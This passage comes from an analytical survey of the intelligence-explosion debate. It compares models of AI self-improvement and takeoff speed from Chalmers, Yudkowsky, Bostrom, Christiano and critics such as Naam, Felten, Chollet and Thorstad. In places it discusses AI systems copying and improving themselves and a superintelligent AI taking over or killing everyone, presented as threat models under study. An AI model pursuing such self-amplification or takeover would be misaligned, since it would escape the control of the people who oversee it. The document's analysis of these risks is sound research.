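The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to the paper. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers expressed "a mild disappointment" that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis.

### An explosion without "intelligence"

A philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk complained on the website of IEET, a futurist think tank, that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines them, but the definitions assume a scale of intelligence on which the distance from a mouse to a person is meaningful. Chalmers acknowledged that for any scale on which the argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps its logarithm, on which it fails. He therefore restricted the argument to scales that roughly match people's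 intuitions about intelligence.

He also gave a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires an ability G, such as programming, for which systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. It also requires an ability H that people care about, such as doing science, which rises when G rises far enough. If people can create a system with more G than they have, both G and H will explode.

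This version partly answers Hanson's suspicion that "intelligence" means many different abilities, because a single self-amplifying ability is enough to start the process. But someone must still show that the other abilities would improve along with it. Chalmers thought such a link more plausible for science than for happiness, and called the general question open.

He thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to continue. He had discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

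Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so an AI would have a reason to improve itself whatever its designers had asked it to do. They also listed advantages that a human-level AI would have just by being software. It could use more hardware, copy itself, edit its own code and coordinate with copies that shared its goals.

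These advantages are good reasons to expect AI to go beyond the human level. They are weaker evidence for an explosion, because an AI can move from one computer to a thousand only once, and the next thousandfold increase needs a million computers. The chapter appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, an academic collection published by Springer. According to MIRI, its researchers and associates wrote four of the book's 20 chapters, so the academic literature still came partly from people who had been making the case online.

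### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky agreed that the proportionality thesis was the main issue, and asked what evidence could settle it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described the issue as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which then allow it to do more thinking. He borrowed the multiplication factor k from Fermi's pile to distinguish three outcomes:

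- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Exponentially more work brings only a linear gain, so w units of work return log(w). If w is 1,000, the first return is 6.908 units. Adding those to the original work raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds hardly change it.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** The world economy is full of intelligent people who reinvest what they produce, and it has grown roughly exponentially. AIs would gradually raise the growth rate. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
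- **Explosion (k well above 1, with quick reinvestment).** This was Yudkowsky's own view, based as in 2008 on an AI's ability to improve its own mind.

Fermi's pile illustrates why quick reinvestment matters. Its k was 1.0006 counting the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge after a delay, and 0.9946 without them. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. In AI, an improvement that has to wait for a new chip factory is like a delayed neutron, while rewriting code or renting computers is like a prompt one. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour grows about 6,300-fold in a year if the opportunities last, far more than one that returns a hundredfold once a year.

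Yudkowsky then listed historical evidence, which pointed in several directions. Chess alone gave two answers. If the program stays the same, exponentially more computing power lets it search only linearly more moves ahead, and its Elo rating also rises linearly, which resembles a fizzle. But better programs brought large gains on less hardware. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 at 11.8 billion operations per second, and the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion. (The comparison is generous to the software, because Deep Blue also had hundreds of custom chess chips that this count leaves out.)

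He drew a new argument from the size of the human brain, which consumes about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation had let the brain do the same thinking with 19%, and extra thinking were worth very little, evolution would have kept the saving and the brain would have shrunk. Instead, brains grew about fourfold while their algorithms improved, so the better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lighting, for example, can lead people to spend more on light.

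This is a good argument against sharply diminishing returns over that stretch of evolution, but Yudkowsky conceded that it yields almost no numbers. It also measures returns in surviving offspring, which is not the same as thinking ability. For example, John von Neumann, his usual example of extreme intelligence, had one child. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than modern people, which suggests that the returns had levelled off by the end of that period.

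He still thought, as he had in 2008, that the pace of human evolution counted against diminishing returns, but he raised another problem with this evidence. If intelligence never evolves on a planet, nobody is there to notice how difficult it was to evolve.

Yudkowsky concluded that no single law of growth covered all these cases, and that researchers should model the causes behind each curve. He cited the economist Robert Lucas, who had warned in 1976 that a measured relation between inflation and unemployment might not hold if the central bank changed its policy. In the same way, growth curves measured while human brains stayed the same might not hold if the brains changed.

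He presented all this as an open problem. He admitted that his own model made only "vague qualitative predictions". He thought an AI might take anything from seconds to years to go from sustained self-improvement to superintelligence. He wanted each side to write down its curves for the returns on investment and say which historical observations would prove them wrong.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

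The argument reached a general audience through Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, whose dense book on the subject became a *Times* best-seller, as The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) recounts. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, put the speed of a takeoff into one formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply most of the effort at first, but the system may reach a "crossover", after which it supplies most of it.

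Suppose an AI past the crossover puts all its intelligence, I, into improving itself, so that optimisation power equals I, and its first doubling takes a year. If recalcitrance is constant, I grows twice as fast each time it doubles. Every doubling therefore takes a year, and a thousandfold gain takes ten years.

Now suppose that recalcitrance rises as fast as the power applied. The two cancel out, and I grows by the same amount each year, from 1 to 2, 3, 4 and so on. The AI keeps improving itself, but there is no explosion, because each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The second takes two years, the third takes four, and a thousandfold gain takes about a thousand years.

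More generally, if recalcitrance is proportional to I^q, the growth exponent p is 1 − q:

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | p | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to I | 0 | about 1,000 years |
| Rises with the square root of I | 0.5 | 75 years |
| Stays constant | 1 | 10 years |
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | 2 | just under 2 years |

Bostrom worked through a case of the last kind. He supposed that a roughly constant human effort had been doubling a system's capability every 18 months, about the historical rate for hardware and software combined. Exponential growth under constant effort implies that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. If recalcitrance kept falling this way past the crossover, the next doubling would take 7.5 months, and capability would become infinite 18 months after the crossover.

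But the effort behind those historical gains was not constant. Yudkowsky had noted a year earlier that Intel's investment in research had grown exponentially, though more slowly than the power of its chips. If effort had doubled every 36 months while capability doubled every 18, the same reasoning would give a p of 1.5. If both had doubled every 18 months, p would be 1 and the infinity would disappear. Bostrom offered the case only as an illustration, but it shows that the predicted growth depends heavily on measuring effort as well as results.

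### Would recalcitrance be low?

Bostrom expected a takeoff lasting minutes to years to be more likely than one lasting decades, partly because he thought recalcitrance might be low around the human level. He gave several reasons:

- One missing insight might hold AI back until everything else was ready, so that AI would jump from below human level to far above it.
- People may mistake steady progress for stagnation, because everything less capable than a dull person looks equally stupid to them. On a wider scale, the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny.
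- An AI that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at a computer's speed, could master the Library of Congress within weeks.
- Its owners could quickly buy more hardware. A program that ran on one personal computer could run on thousands for about a million dollars.

Bostrom added that the first human-level AI might already need expensive supercomputers, and that adding more of them would be hard. He did not rule out a slow takeoff.

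Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, found the case weak. In her notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), and the discussion below them, she argued that developers would probably have used up the spare hardware and text before AI reached human level, and that each could give only a single boost. She was largely right about the text, since developers trained later language models on much of the internet while the models were still well below human level at most work.

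Grace also observed that a single missing insight could hold up any technology, yet large jumps of this kind seem rare. She thought the village idiot argument explains why people might overestimate recalcitrance, but not why recalcitrance would be low.

That left growing effort as the main reason to expect a fast takeoff. Bostrom thought a project would attract much more money and many more researchers once it looked promising. Grace checked one case, renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980, and saw surprisingly little relation between funding and technical progress. She did not study this single example closely, but it is a reason not to assume that more effort brings proportionately faster progress.

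### Six kinds of algorithm

Grace had already made the first systematic attempt to bring data to the question, in a study that MIRI published to shed light on Yudkowsky's open problem. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected records of how fast existing software had improved:

| Domain | Progress |
|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 5–15% a year in recent competitions |
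| Chess and Go | About 50 Elo points a year in chess over four decades, and one stone (a step in playing strength) a year in Go over three |
| Factoring large numbers | The record grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades |
| Physics simulations | Large gains, roughly half of them from hardware |
| Mixed integer programming (optimisation where some quantities must be whole numbers) | Some algorithms roughly doubled in speed each year |
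| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, with faster recent progress in some vision tasks |

Overall, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. Progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year, which is some evidence against the sudden insights that Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought possible. The machine learning result dates from just before the field's rapid growth. AI Impacts, a research group, later cautioned that the findings did not cover anything after 2013.

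Grace suggested that if algorithms reliably took between six months and five years to double in performance, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. Her own figures vary more widely. Satisfiability programs improved by 5 to 15% a year, which would double their performance in five to 14 years, while the fastest-improving optimisation programs doubled theirs in one year. Some of the fast cases were also unrepresentative, because people had pointed them out after seeing how much they had improved.

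The choice of scale, as with Elo ratings in chess, is one limit on what these data can show about an explosion. Grace thought the right scale was probably the one researchers use to measure their inputs.

The other problem is that she had little information about those inputs. In Bostrom's terms, she had measured the rate of improvement but not the optimisation power, so she could not calculate recalcitrance. Nine years later, Thompson and Sherry (2022) drew on 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers for a much broader survey, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*. They described earlier work, including hers, as limited to particular algorithms.

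### What the formal versions still assumed

Chalmers and Bostrom made it much easier to identify where people disagreed, but in their main models a single number describes a system and research needs only better thinking. Bostrom's equation for an AI past the crossover has no separate term for experiments that take a fixed time, though he discussed hardware delays elsewhere. The writer Kevin Kelly objected that slower processes would soon hold up faster thinking, and Grace included his criticism in her notes.

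She also listed unstated assumptions that Bostrom's argument needed. One was that recalcitrance would not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence, which is the proportionality thesis in another form. Another was that a fast-growing project would either explode or soon reach the crossover.

Grace used Google to show how far away a crossover can be. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, a search engine that is 10% faster saves them 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. Google would have to supply almost everything its staff relied on at work for a 10% improvement in its products to make them nearly 10% more productive.

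## The case that returns to intelligence diminish

Between 2014 and 2024, several critics argued that the work of improving AI would get harder faster than AI got better at it. Most of them accepted that AI could surpass people but doubted that runaway growth would follow. In Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity*, Naam said he was completely sure that smarter-than-human machines were possible in principle. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wrote in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that he was not predicting that AI would fall short of superhuman intelligence.

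If correct, these objections would have different effects. Some would stop an explosion, because each improvement would take longer than the last. Others would only slow it down by adding time to each round of improvement, or cap it by ending growth at some level. A cap just above human ability would matter much more than one at a million times human ability.

### Problems that get harder faster than minds get better

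*The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (Naam, 2014) compared designing a mind to simulating molecules. A dollar bought trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, yet chemists still found molecules hard to simulate. Exact solutions are out of reach for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximations take work that grows with the square of the problem's size. If designing minds is similar, designing a mind twice as intelligent would take four times as much work.

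Naam's example starts with an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. If the team's ability is 1 and the AI's is 2, the AI can do twice as much design work as the team in the same time. Because the work needed to design an AI rises with the square of that AI's ability, doing twice the work produces a successor with an ability of only 2.83 (2 × √2), about 40% above the first AI's. The next AI is 19% better than that one, and the one after it 9% better. No successor reaches 4, twice the first AI's ability.

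The limit depends heavily on how steeply the work rises:

| Work needed to design a mind of ability N | Limit on ability (team = 1) |
|---|---|
| N | None |
| N^1.1 | 2,048 |
| N^1.5 | 8 |
| N² | 4 |
| N³ | 2.8 |

Naam's example also assumes that every AI designs its successor from scratch in a fixed time. In an earlier version, the AI could only design a successor 70% as intelligent as itself, and Gwern pointed out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that it could do better by copying itself. Naam's corrected figures avoid this absurdity, but his AIs still discard their predecessors' work. If each one instead builds on the existing design, the limit disappears. With work rising as N², ability grows by about 2 units in the time Naam allows for each generation, and it passes 4 after the first. Growth then continues linearly without end, with a growth exponent of 0. Naam's conclusion that there would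 be no explosion therefore still holds if work does rise as N², but his only evidence for that is the analogy with chemistry.

Gwern's main reply was that complexity theory usually describes how hard it is to solve the worst cases exactly, which an AI may not need to do. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a hard problem, but people have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the best possible. Gwern also cited AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system for protein folding, which was one of Naam's own examples of a hard problem. In 2020 it predicted many protein structures almost as accurately as laboratory experiments, without simulating the physics exactly.

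Gwern also argued that a small advantage can matter a great deal. By his figures, the best chess program of 2016 would beat world champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak in about 94% of games and 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's. Each extra neuron presumably added less than the one before, but the consequences were still enormous. These examples are good evidence that AI could become very powerful despite diminishing returns, but not that its progress would speed up.

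In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, the novelist and programmer Hertling (2014) agreed with Naam that a hard takeoff was unlikely, and added a reason. Suppose the first AI needs 10,000 computers and wants to test 1,000 ideas for improving itself. If each idea takes ten hours of training and two hours of tests, and there is no spare hardware to try several ideas at once, one round takes 1.4 years. But Hertling expected falling hardware costs to let the same AI run on 100 computers ten years later and on one computer ten years after that, so there could be a civilisation of such AIs within 20 years. This might be a singularity in the futurist's sense, but it would not be an intelligence explosion if the growth came from cheaper hardware rather than from AI improving AI.

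Naam's other evidence was that companies are already more intelligent than any person and have not set off an intelligence explosion. Intel used tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, yet the time for each doubling stayed roughly constant. This is a real feedback loop, but engineers did much of the work, and their brains did not improve. The result could be different if the designers improved too.

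Naam also saw little incentive to build AI with a mind of its own, since nobody wants a car that refuses to drive into certain neighbourhoods. He was largely right about what customers wanted, but AI does not need a mind of its own to help with AI research. Chan and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI was writing most of the code at the companies that build it.

### Felten's logarithm

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, expressed the objection as an equation around the start of 2018, in a series of posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He had first argued that machine intelligence could not grow to infinity, and he concluded that it could not grow faster than exponentially. This doesn't follow, because Kurzweil's doubly exponential curve grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity. Ord considers growth of this kind important but neglected.

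Felten next argued that exponential growth need not feel like an explosion. A savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially without making its owner unimaginably rich. Computing power had improved about ten-billion-fold, but he thought this had not changed the nature of human existence.

His main evidence was a graph of computer chess. Over more than 30 years, Elo ratings had risen in a straight line while hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, he suggested, the speed at which intelligence I grows might be proportional only to its logarithm:

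dI/dt = k log I

Over time T, intelligence then grows roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Suppose that I starts at 10 and the first doubling takes a year:

| Gain in intelligence | Constant speed | Felten's equation | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 9 years | 6.4 years | 3.3 years |
| Hundredfold | 99 years | 46 years | 6.6 years |
| Thousandfold | 999 years | 332 years | 10 years |

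If a machine's intelligence, I, rises a thousandfold from 10 to 10,000, its base-ten logarithm rises from 1 to 4, so the machine improves itself only four times as fast. If Felten's equation is right, greater intelligence speeds up self-improvement, but not enough to cause an explosion.

Felten didn't claim to know that machine design works this way, though he found it very plausible. He was right that the possibility undermines Good's word "unquestionably". But the chess graph gives the equation little support. The zero point of Elo ratings is arbitrary, so only differences between ratings are meaningful, and it makes no sense to say that a program with twice the rating should do research twice as fast. Ord's chess example shows that the same record is exponential when measured in odds.

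Felten's equation also makes the less obvious assumption that every unit of intelligence takes the same amount of research to add. Going from 20 units to 40 then takes twice as much research as going from 10 to 20, and each later doubling takes twice as much as the one before. Economists have measured how quickly research gets harder in some fields.

### Ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, is the best-known measurement of declining research productivity. It found that Moore's law continued only because the semiconductor industry put about 18 times as much research effort into each doubling in 2014 as it had in 1971.

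*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, compares this with figures from other fields. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad likens research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. AI researchers might fish faster than people, but the remaining fish would still be harder to catch.

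These figures show that returns diminish, but not that they diminish fast enough to stop an explosion. If chip density doubled every two years, there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, and an eighteenfold rise in research over that period means each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before.

This helps to answer Hanson's objection to the simple Moore's law loop, which reaches infinity in four years if every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling takes 14% more research than the last, the doublings take 2 years, 1.14 years, 0.65 years and so on, and the loop reaches infinity after about 4.7 years.

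The model is still unrealistic in other ways, but it has a lot of room for error, because the doublings speed up as long as each one raises research output by more than 14%.

With the same figure, Felten's equation gives a thousandfold gain in about nine years, not 332. This still assumes that research speed rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, but each doubling takes 14% more research than the last instead of 100% more. Growth would slow down later, because the difficulty compounds faster than the logarithm grows. Most of the slowness in Felten's example therefore comes from his second assumption, the 100% increase. Nobody knows whether the difficulty of improving an AI's intelligence would rise as slowly as it did for chips.

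In 2023 the software engineer Steve Newman argued that the effort needed to improve AI might rise as fast as AI's ability to supply it, or faster. He imagined a company that spends $10 million a year on manufacturing and pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3% more efficient. The research saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs more than 16 years to recover the cost. It can keep reinvesting its savings without setting off runaway growth. Similarly, millions of copies of an AI with an IQ of 180 might design one with an IQ of 190, whose copies might then design one with an IQ of 195, and so on without ever passing 200.

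Newman claimed only that a slowdown was possible, which was enough to answer people who treated an explosion as a mathematical certainty. His IQ figures aren't evidence for a slowdown, because IQ ranks people against one another and does not measure how much research they can do.

The company is also an imperfect comparison. One reader replied to Newman that a single firm does a tiny share of the world's research and its rivals soon catch up, whereas humanity as a whole has reinvested its discoveries and grown exponentially for centuries. Another reader accepted that progress in AI would eventually level off, but thought this would be little comfort if it happened after AI had become dangerous.

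Newman suggested comparing the pace of AI progress with the growth in research spending, since progress that depends on ever-larger budgets is evidence against a takeoff. He also wanted to track what kind of work AI was doing, which in 2023 he thought was only routine coding and some help preparing training data. By 2026 AI was writing far more code, though writing code is not the same as choosing research directions.

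### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, objected to the whole idea of a mind improving itself. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and tools, so a better brain alone would achieve little. Yudkowsky answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

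Chollet denied that general intelligence exists, and cited the "no free lunch" theorem. According to this theorem, no problem-solving method beats random guessing when one averages over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied with an example about predicting coin flips. After h heads and t tails, a rule named after the mathematician Laplace puts the probability of heads on the next flip at:

(h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

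After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives about a 67% chance of heads on the next flip. Always predicting 73% does slightly better if that is the coin's true rate, but Laplace's rule can adapt to any rate. A person is more general still, and can notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule can't detect. If every sequence of flips were equally likely, none of these methods would beat guessing. The real world has patterns, so one mind can be more general than another by being able to learn more of them.

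Chollet also pointed out in 2017 that AI systems were extremely specialised. The language models that Chan and colleagues discussed in 2026 have since made this part of his case much weaker.

His argument about culture is harder to dismiss. Children who grow up in the wild do not develop normal human abilities, and a genius born 10,000 years ago would have had little knowledge to build on. Yudkowsky answered with the example of AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 taught itself Go in three days without studying human games and became far better than any person. Human masters had relied on centuries of recorded play. The example shows that a machine can sometimes do without an inherited culture. But Go is a favourable case, because the program can play millions of games against itself and the rules decide who won, while many scientific questions require slow experiments. People also designed AlphaGo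 Zero, and Yudkowsky did not count it as self-improvement.

Chollet then argued that if intelligence were what mattered, people with very high IQs would have extraordinary power, and they mostly don't. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are nearly identical. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for evolution to favour the combination. John von Neumann's brain was not a hundred times larger than normal or a million times faster, so his life is poor evidence about a machine with either advantage. This is a good reply, because the range of human intelligence doesn't show how intelligent a machine could be, just as the cleverest chimpanzee didn't show what people would be able to do.

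Chollet based his case for slow growth on the progress of science. He thought that physics had made no more progress from 1950 to 2000 than from 1900 to 1950, and that self-improving systems generally tend to progress linearly or level off. Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy, which has grown exponentially despite every bottleneck so far. This example refutes Chollet's general claim, but it doesn't show that the percentage growth rate itself increases.

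Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about the recent history of science, but he blamed bureaucracy and the need for every new scientist to learn everything from the beginning. An AI could avoid the second problem by copying what it knows. But Yudkowsky gave no evidence that these causes matter more than the growing difficulty of the problems, which was Chollet's explanation, and the figures for chips and drugs fit that explanation at least as well.

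They also disagreed about whether human brains hold AI research back. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster. He guessed that progress might speed up only fiftyfold, because experiments would still need computers, but thought this was enough to show that brains were a bottleneck. That speedup would be dramatic, but it would happen only once. An explosion would also require the faster researchers to keep relieving the shortage of computing power.

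Chollet later put his view more moderately. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepted that self-improvement is real and can speed up any kind of problem solving, but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. The remaining bottleneck stops an explosion only if it can't be improved or avoided; otherwise it slows the explosion down.

### The burden of proof

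Thorstad's 2024 paper is the most systematic of these criticisms. He granted for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence, but disputed the claim that its growth would then accelerate until it was orders of magnitude beyond people. Even exponential growth can be too slow for this. At 2% a year, a thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years. Fast growth also often ends early. A famous 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite in 2026, but population stopped following that curve long before then.

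He gave five reasons for doubt, which differ in what they would do to an explosion:

| Reason | Thorstad's evidence or example | Effect on an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence | Sustained growth this fast would be very unusual | Lowers confidence in one, without limiting growth |
| Ideas get harder to find | Chips, drugs and crops | Slows it, or stops it if difficulty outruns the added research |
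| Bottlenecks | If a tenth of an algorithm's running time cannot shrink, the whole runs at most ten times faster | Caps the gain until someone removes the bottleneck |
| Physical limits | The best transistors are only about ten atoms across | Caps it at an unknown level |
| Intelligence grows more slowly than hardware | Steady gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks took exponentially more computing power | Slows it, and could stop it in combination with harder ideas |

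The burden-of-proof argument is strongest against people who are confident of a very large, sustained explosion. It has less force against more modest claims. AI progress could accelerate for a few years, then level off, and still leave people far behind.

Thorstad then examined the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom. He objected that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from a single moment at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Nobody denies that returns can be high early on, but an explosion needs them to stay high through many rounds of improvement.

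He also accused Chalmers of confusing intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Walsh had made a similar complaint, quoted in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. Both are right that the link needs evidence, but an AI trained specifically for AI research would have the relevant ability, whatever its general intelligence.

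Thorstad thought that three of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance described plausible improvements without showing that they would last: refining a brain emulation, reading the Library of Congress and buying more hardware. Two others, a sudden software insight and a shift to more general reasoning, seemed to him to restate the hope of an explosion without offering evidence for it.

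His last criticism was that Bostrom had misread history in assuming that roughly constant effort produced Moore's law. Thorstad was right about the effort, but went too far in concluding that the recalcitrance of hardware had risen. He defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more *unit* of improvement, while the eighteenfold figure is for one more *doubling*. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971, so the effort for each added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Using the correct effort in Bostrom's example lowers the growth exponent from 2 to about 1.8, which is still explosive.

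Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends mainly on his claim that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. He noted that transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and doubted that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. That seems right, but the performance records he cites are hard to interpret. Some scales have a maximum, such as the accuracy of weather forecasts, so progress on them has to slow near the top. A reader of the LessWrong post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* made a similar objection to curves from AI tests, whose designers choose questions that are difficult but not impossible for current systems.

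*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply by Tom Davidson and a co-author to Thorstad and other sceptics, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. It also presents evidence that strong growth is plausible in machine learning, where returns may differ from those in chips or drugs.

In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter questioned its assumption that twice as much computing power gives twice as many useful AI researchers. The commenter argued that identical copies would share blind spots, and that running five copies of a chatbot does not make the best idea five times as good. Davidson's co-author replied with the example of an imaginary researcher called Ava. Copies of Ava could learn different things and work on different problems, while a company that hired more people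 would eventually have to settle for less talented ones. The commenter agreed that a few copies of Ava would help almost in proportion to their number, but expected diminishing returns from a company made up only of Avas.

Yudkowsky had used a chess game to make a related point against Chollet. Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that many human brains combine badly, because speech carries so little information between them. AI copies may combine much better if they can share their thoughts more directly. Otherwise, a developer with a million AI researchers may get far less than a million times the work of one.

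## Fast change without a sudden jump

Some people think the returns to AI research are high enough for an intelligence explosion but still don't expect a foom. Hanson held roughly this view in 2008, but he expected brain emulations to come first, and machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain emulation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano has replaced Hanson as the leading gradualist, reviving some of Hanson's arguments and adding his own in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*.

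Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about the years before superintelligence. Christiano expects weaker AI to transform the economy first, while Yudkowsky expects the world to look fairly ordinary until shortly before superintelligence arrives.

### Four years before one

Christiano's essay defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, whereas the world economy now grows by 3 or 4%. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore be faster than the world economy has ever grown.

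The test also allows for a lot of acceleration. If successive doublings take 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, takeoff counts as slow, even though this curve reaches infinity only four years after the four-year doubling ends. If world output has a constant growth exponent p, takeoff counts as slow when p is greater than 1 and at most 3. The borderline case is p = 3, where successive doublings take 16, 4 and 1 years.

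AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found such doublings only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. A fast takeoff would therefore break a pattern that has held for about 5,000 years. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%.

One weakness of the test is that it measures the effects of AI on the economy, not the speed of AI progress. If AI improved steadily for five years while regulation kept most of it out of use, output might never double in four years, and takeoff would count as fast. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online conversation, Yudkowsky expected something like this, with growth staying near 5% a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone. He pointed out that people could already design a vaccine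 in a day but needed years to get permission to sell it.

Christiano's main argument is that before there is an incredibly powerful AI, there will be a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful. If a company can raise money to build an AI that could take over the world, another company could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to build a less powerful one that would still transform it. By the time AI became powerful enough for a foom, many rivals would have been investing heavily for years, and the easy gains would be gone.

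Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. Suppose human researchers double AI capability every year. An AI working alone is much slower at first, but it gets faster. It overtakes the researchers when it can also double AI capability in about a year, and after that the doublings take six months, then three, and so on. He asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its capability in ten seconds.

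In reply, Yudkowsky returned to his comparison with Fermi's pile. A tiny increase in the multiplication factor can take a process past the threshold, so an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or an hour, before one that is great at it. But just above the threshold, growth is fast only if each round of improvement is very short.

In a second conversation a week later, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found a clearer way to put the disagreement. Christiano imagined a graph of how long each AI system would need to foom without human help, and guessed that this time might halve every year. If so, an AI that needed two years would come about 13 years before one that needed two hours, and would foom first. Cotra suggested that the time was infinite for existing systems, because they would never foom. Yudkowsky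 expected it to drop from infinity to a small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a large number and then shrink. Christiano agreed that this was probably their main disagreement.

### How often technology jumps

Christiano's argument depends on technology usually improving without big jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for exceptions in 38 trends. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and then rose by 30 units in one step, that was a 30-year jump.

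*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of which were worth at least a century. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a century or more. Only ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, caused a jump of a century or more that also clearly broke with the earlier trend.

The size of a jump depends heavily on how slow progress had been before. AI Impacts (2015) gives these figures for the speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic:

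| Year | Transport | Speed in knots | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Columbus's second voyage | 5.8 | 1,465 years |
| 1884 | The steamship *Oregon* | 18.6 | 10 years |
| 1919 | First World War bomber | 106 | 351 years |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor aircraft | 174 | 19 years |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation aircraft | 288 | 25 years |
| 1957 | R-7 missile | about 10,000 | about 500 years |

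The missile was about 35 times as fast as the Constellation, but it counts as a much smaller jump than Columbus's voyage at under six knots, because ships had improved so slowly before him. AI has been improving quickly, so even a jump equal to ten years' progress would be an enormous change.

About 32% of the trends AI Impacts studied had a jump that was both large and a clear break. That share is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose areas where they suspected jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey on LessWrong, counted 12 big jumps among 50 technologies. It supposed that about a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would make the share 8%.

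Many of the jumps also had little effect on the wider world. AI Impacts found four jumps of more than a century in the length of the longest bridge span, and none transformed the economy. The study supports Christiano's view that large jumps are unusual, but they are common enough that this evidence alone can't rule one out for AI.

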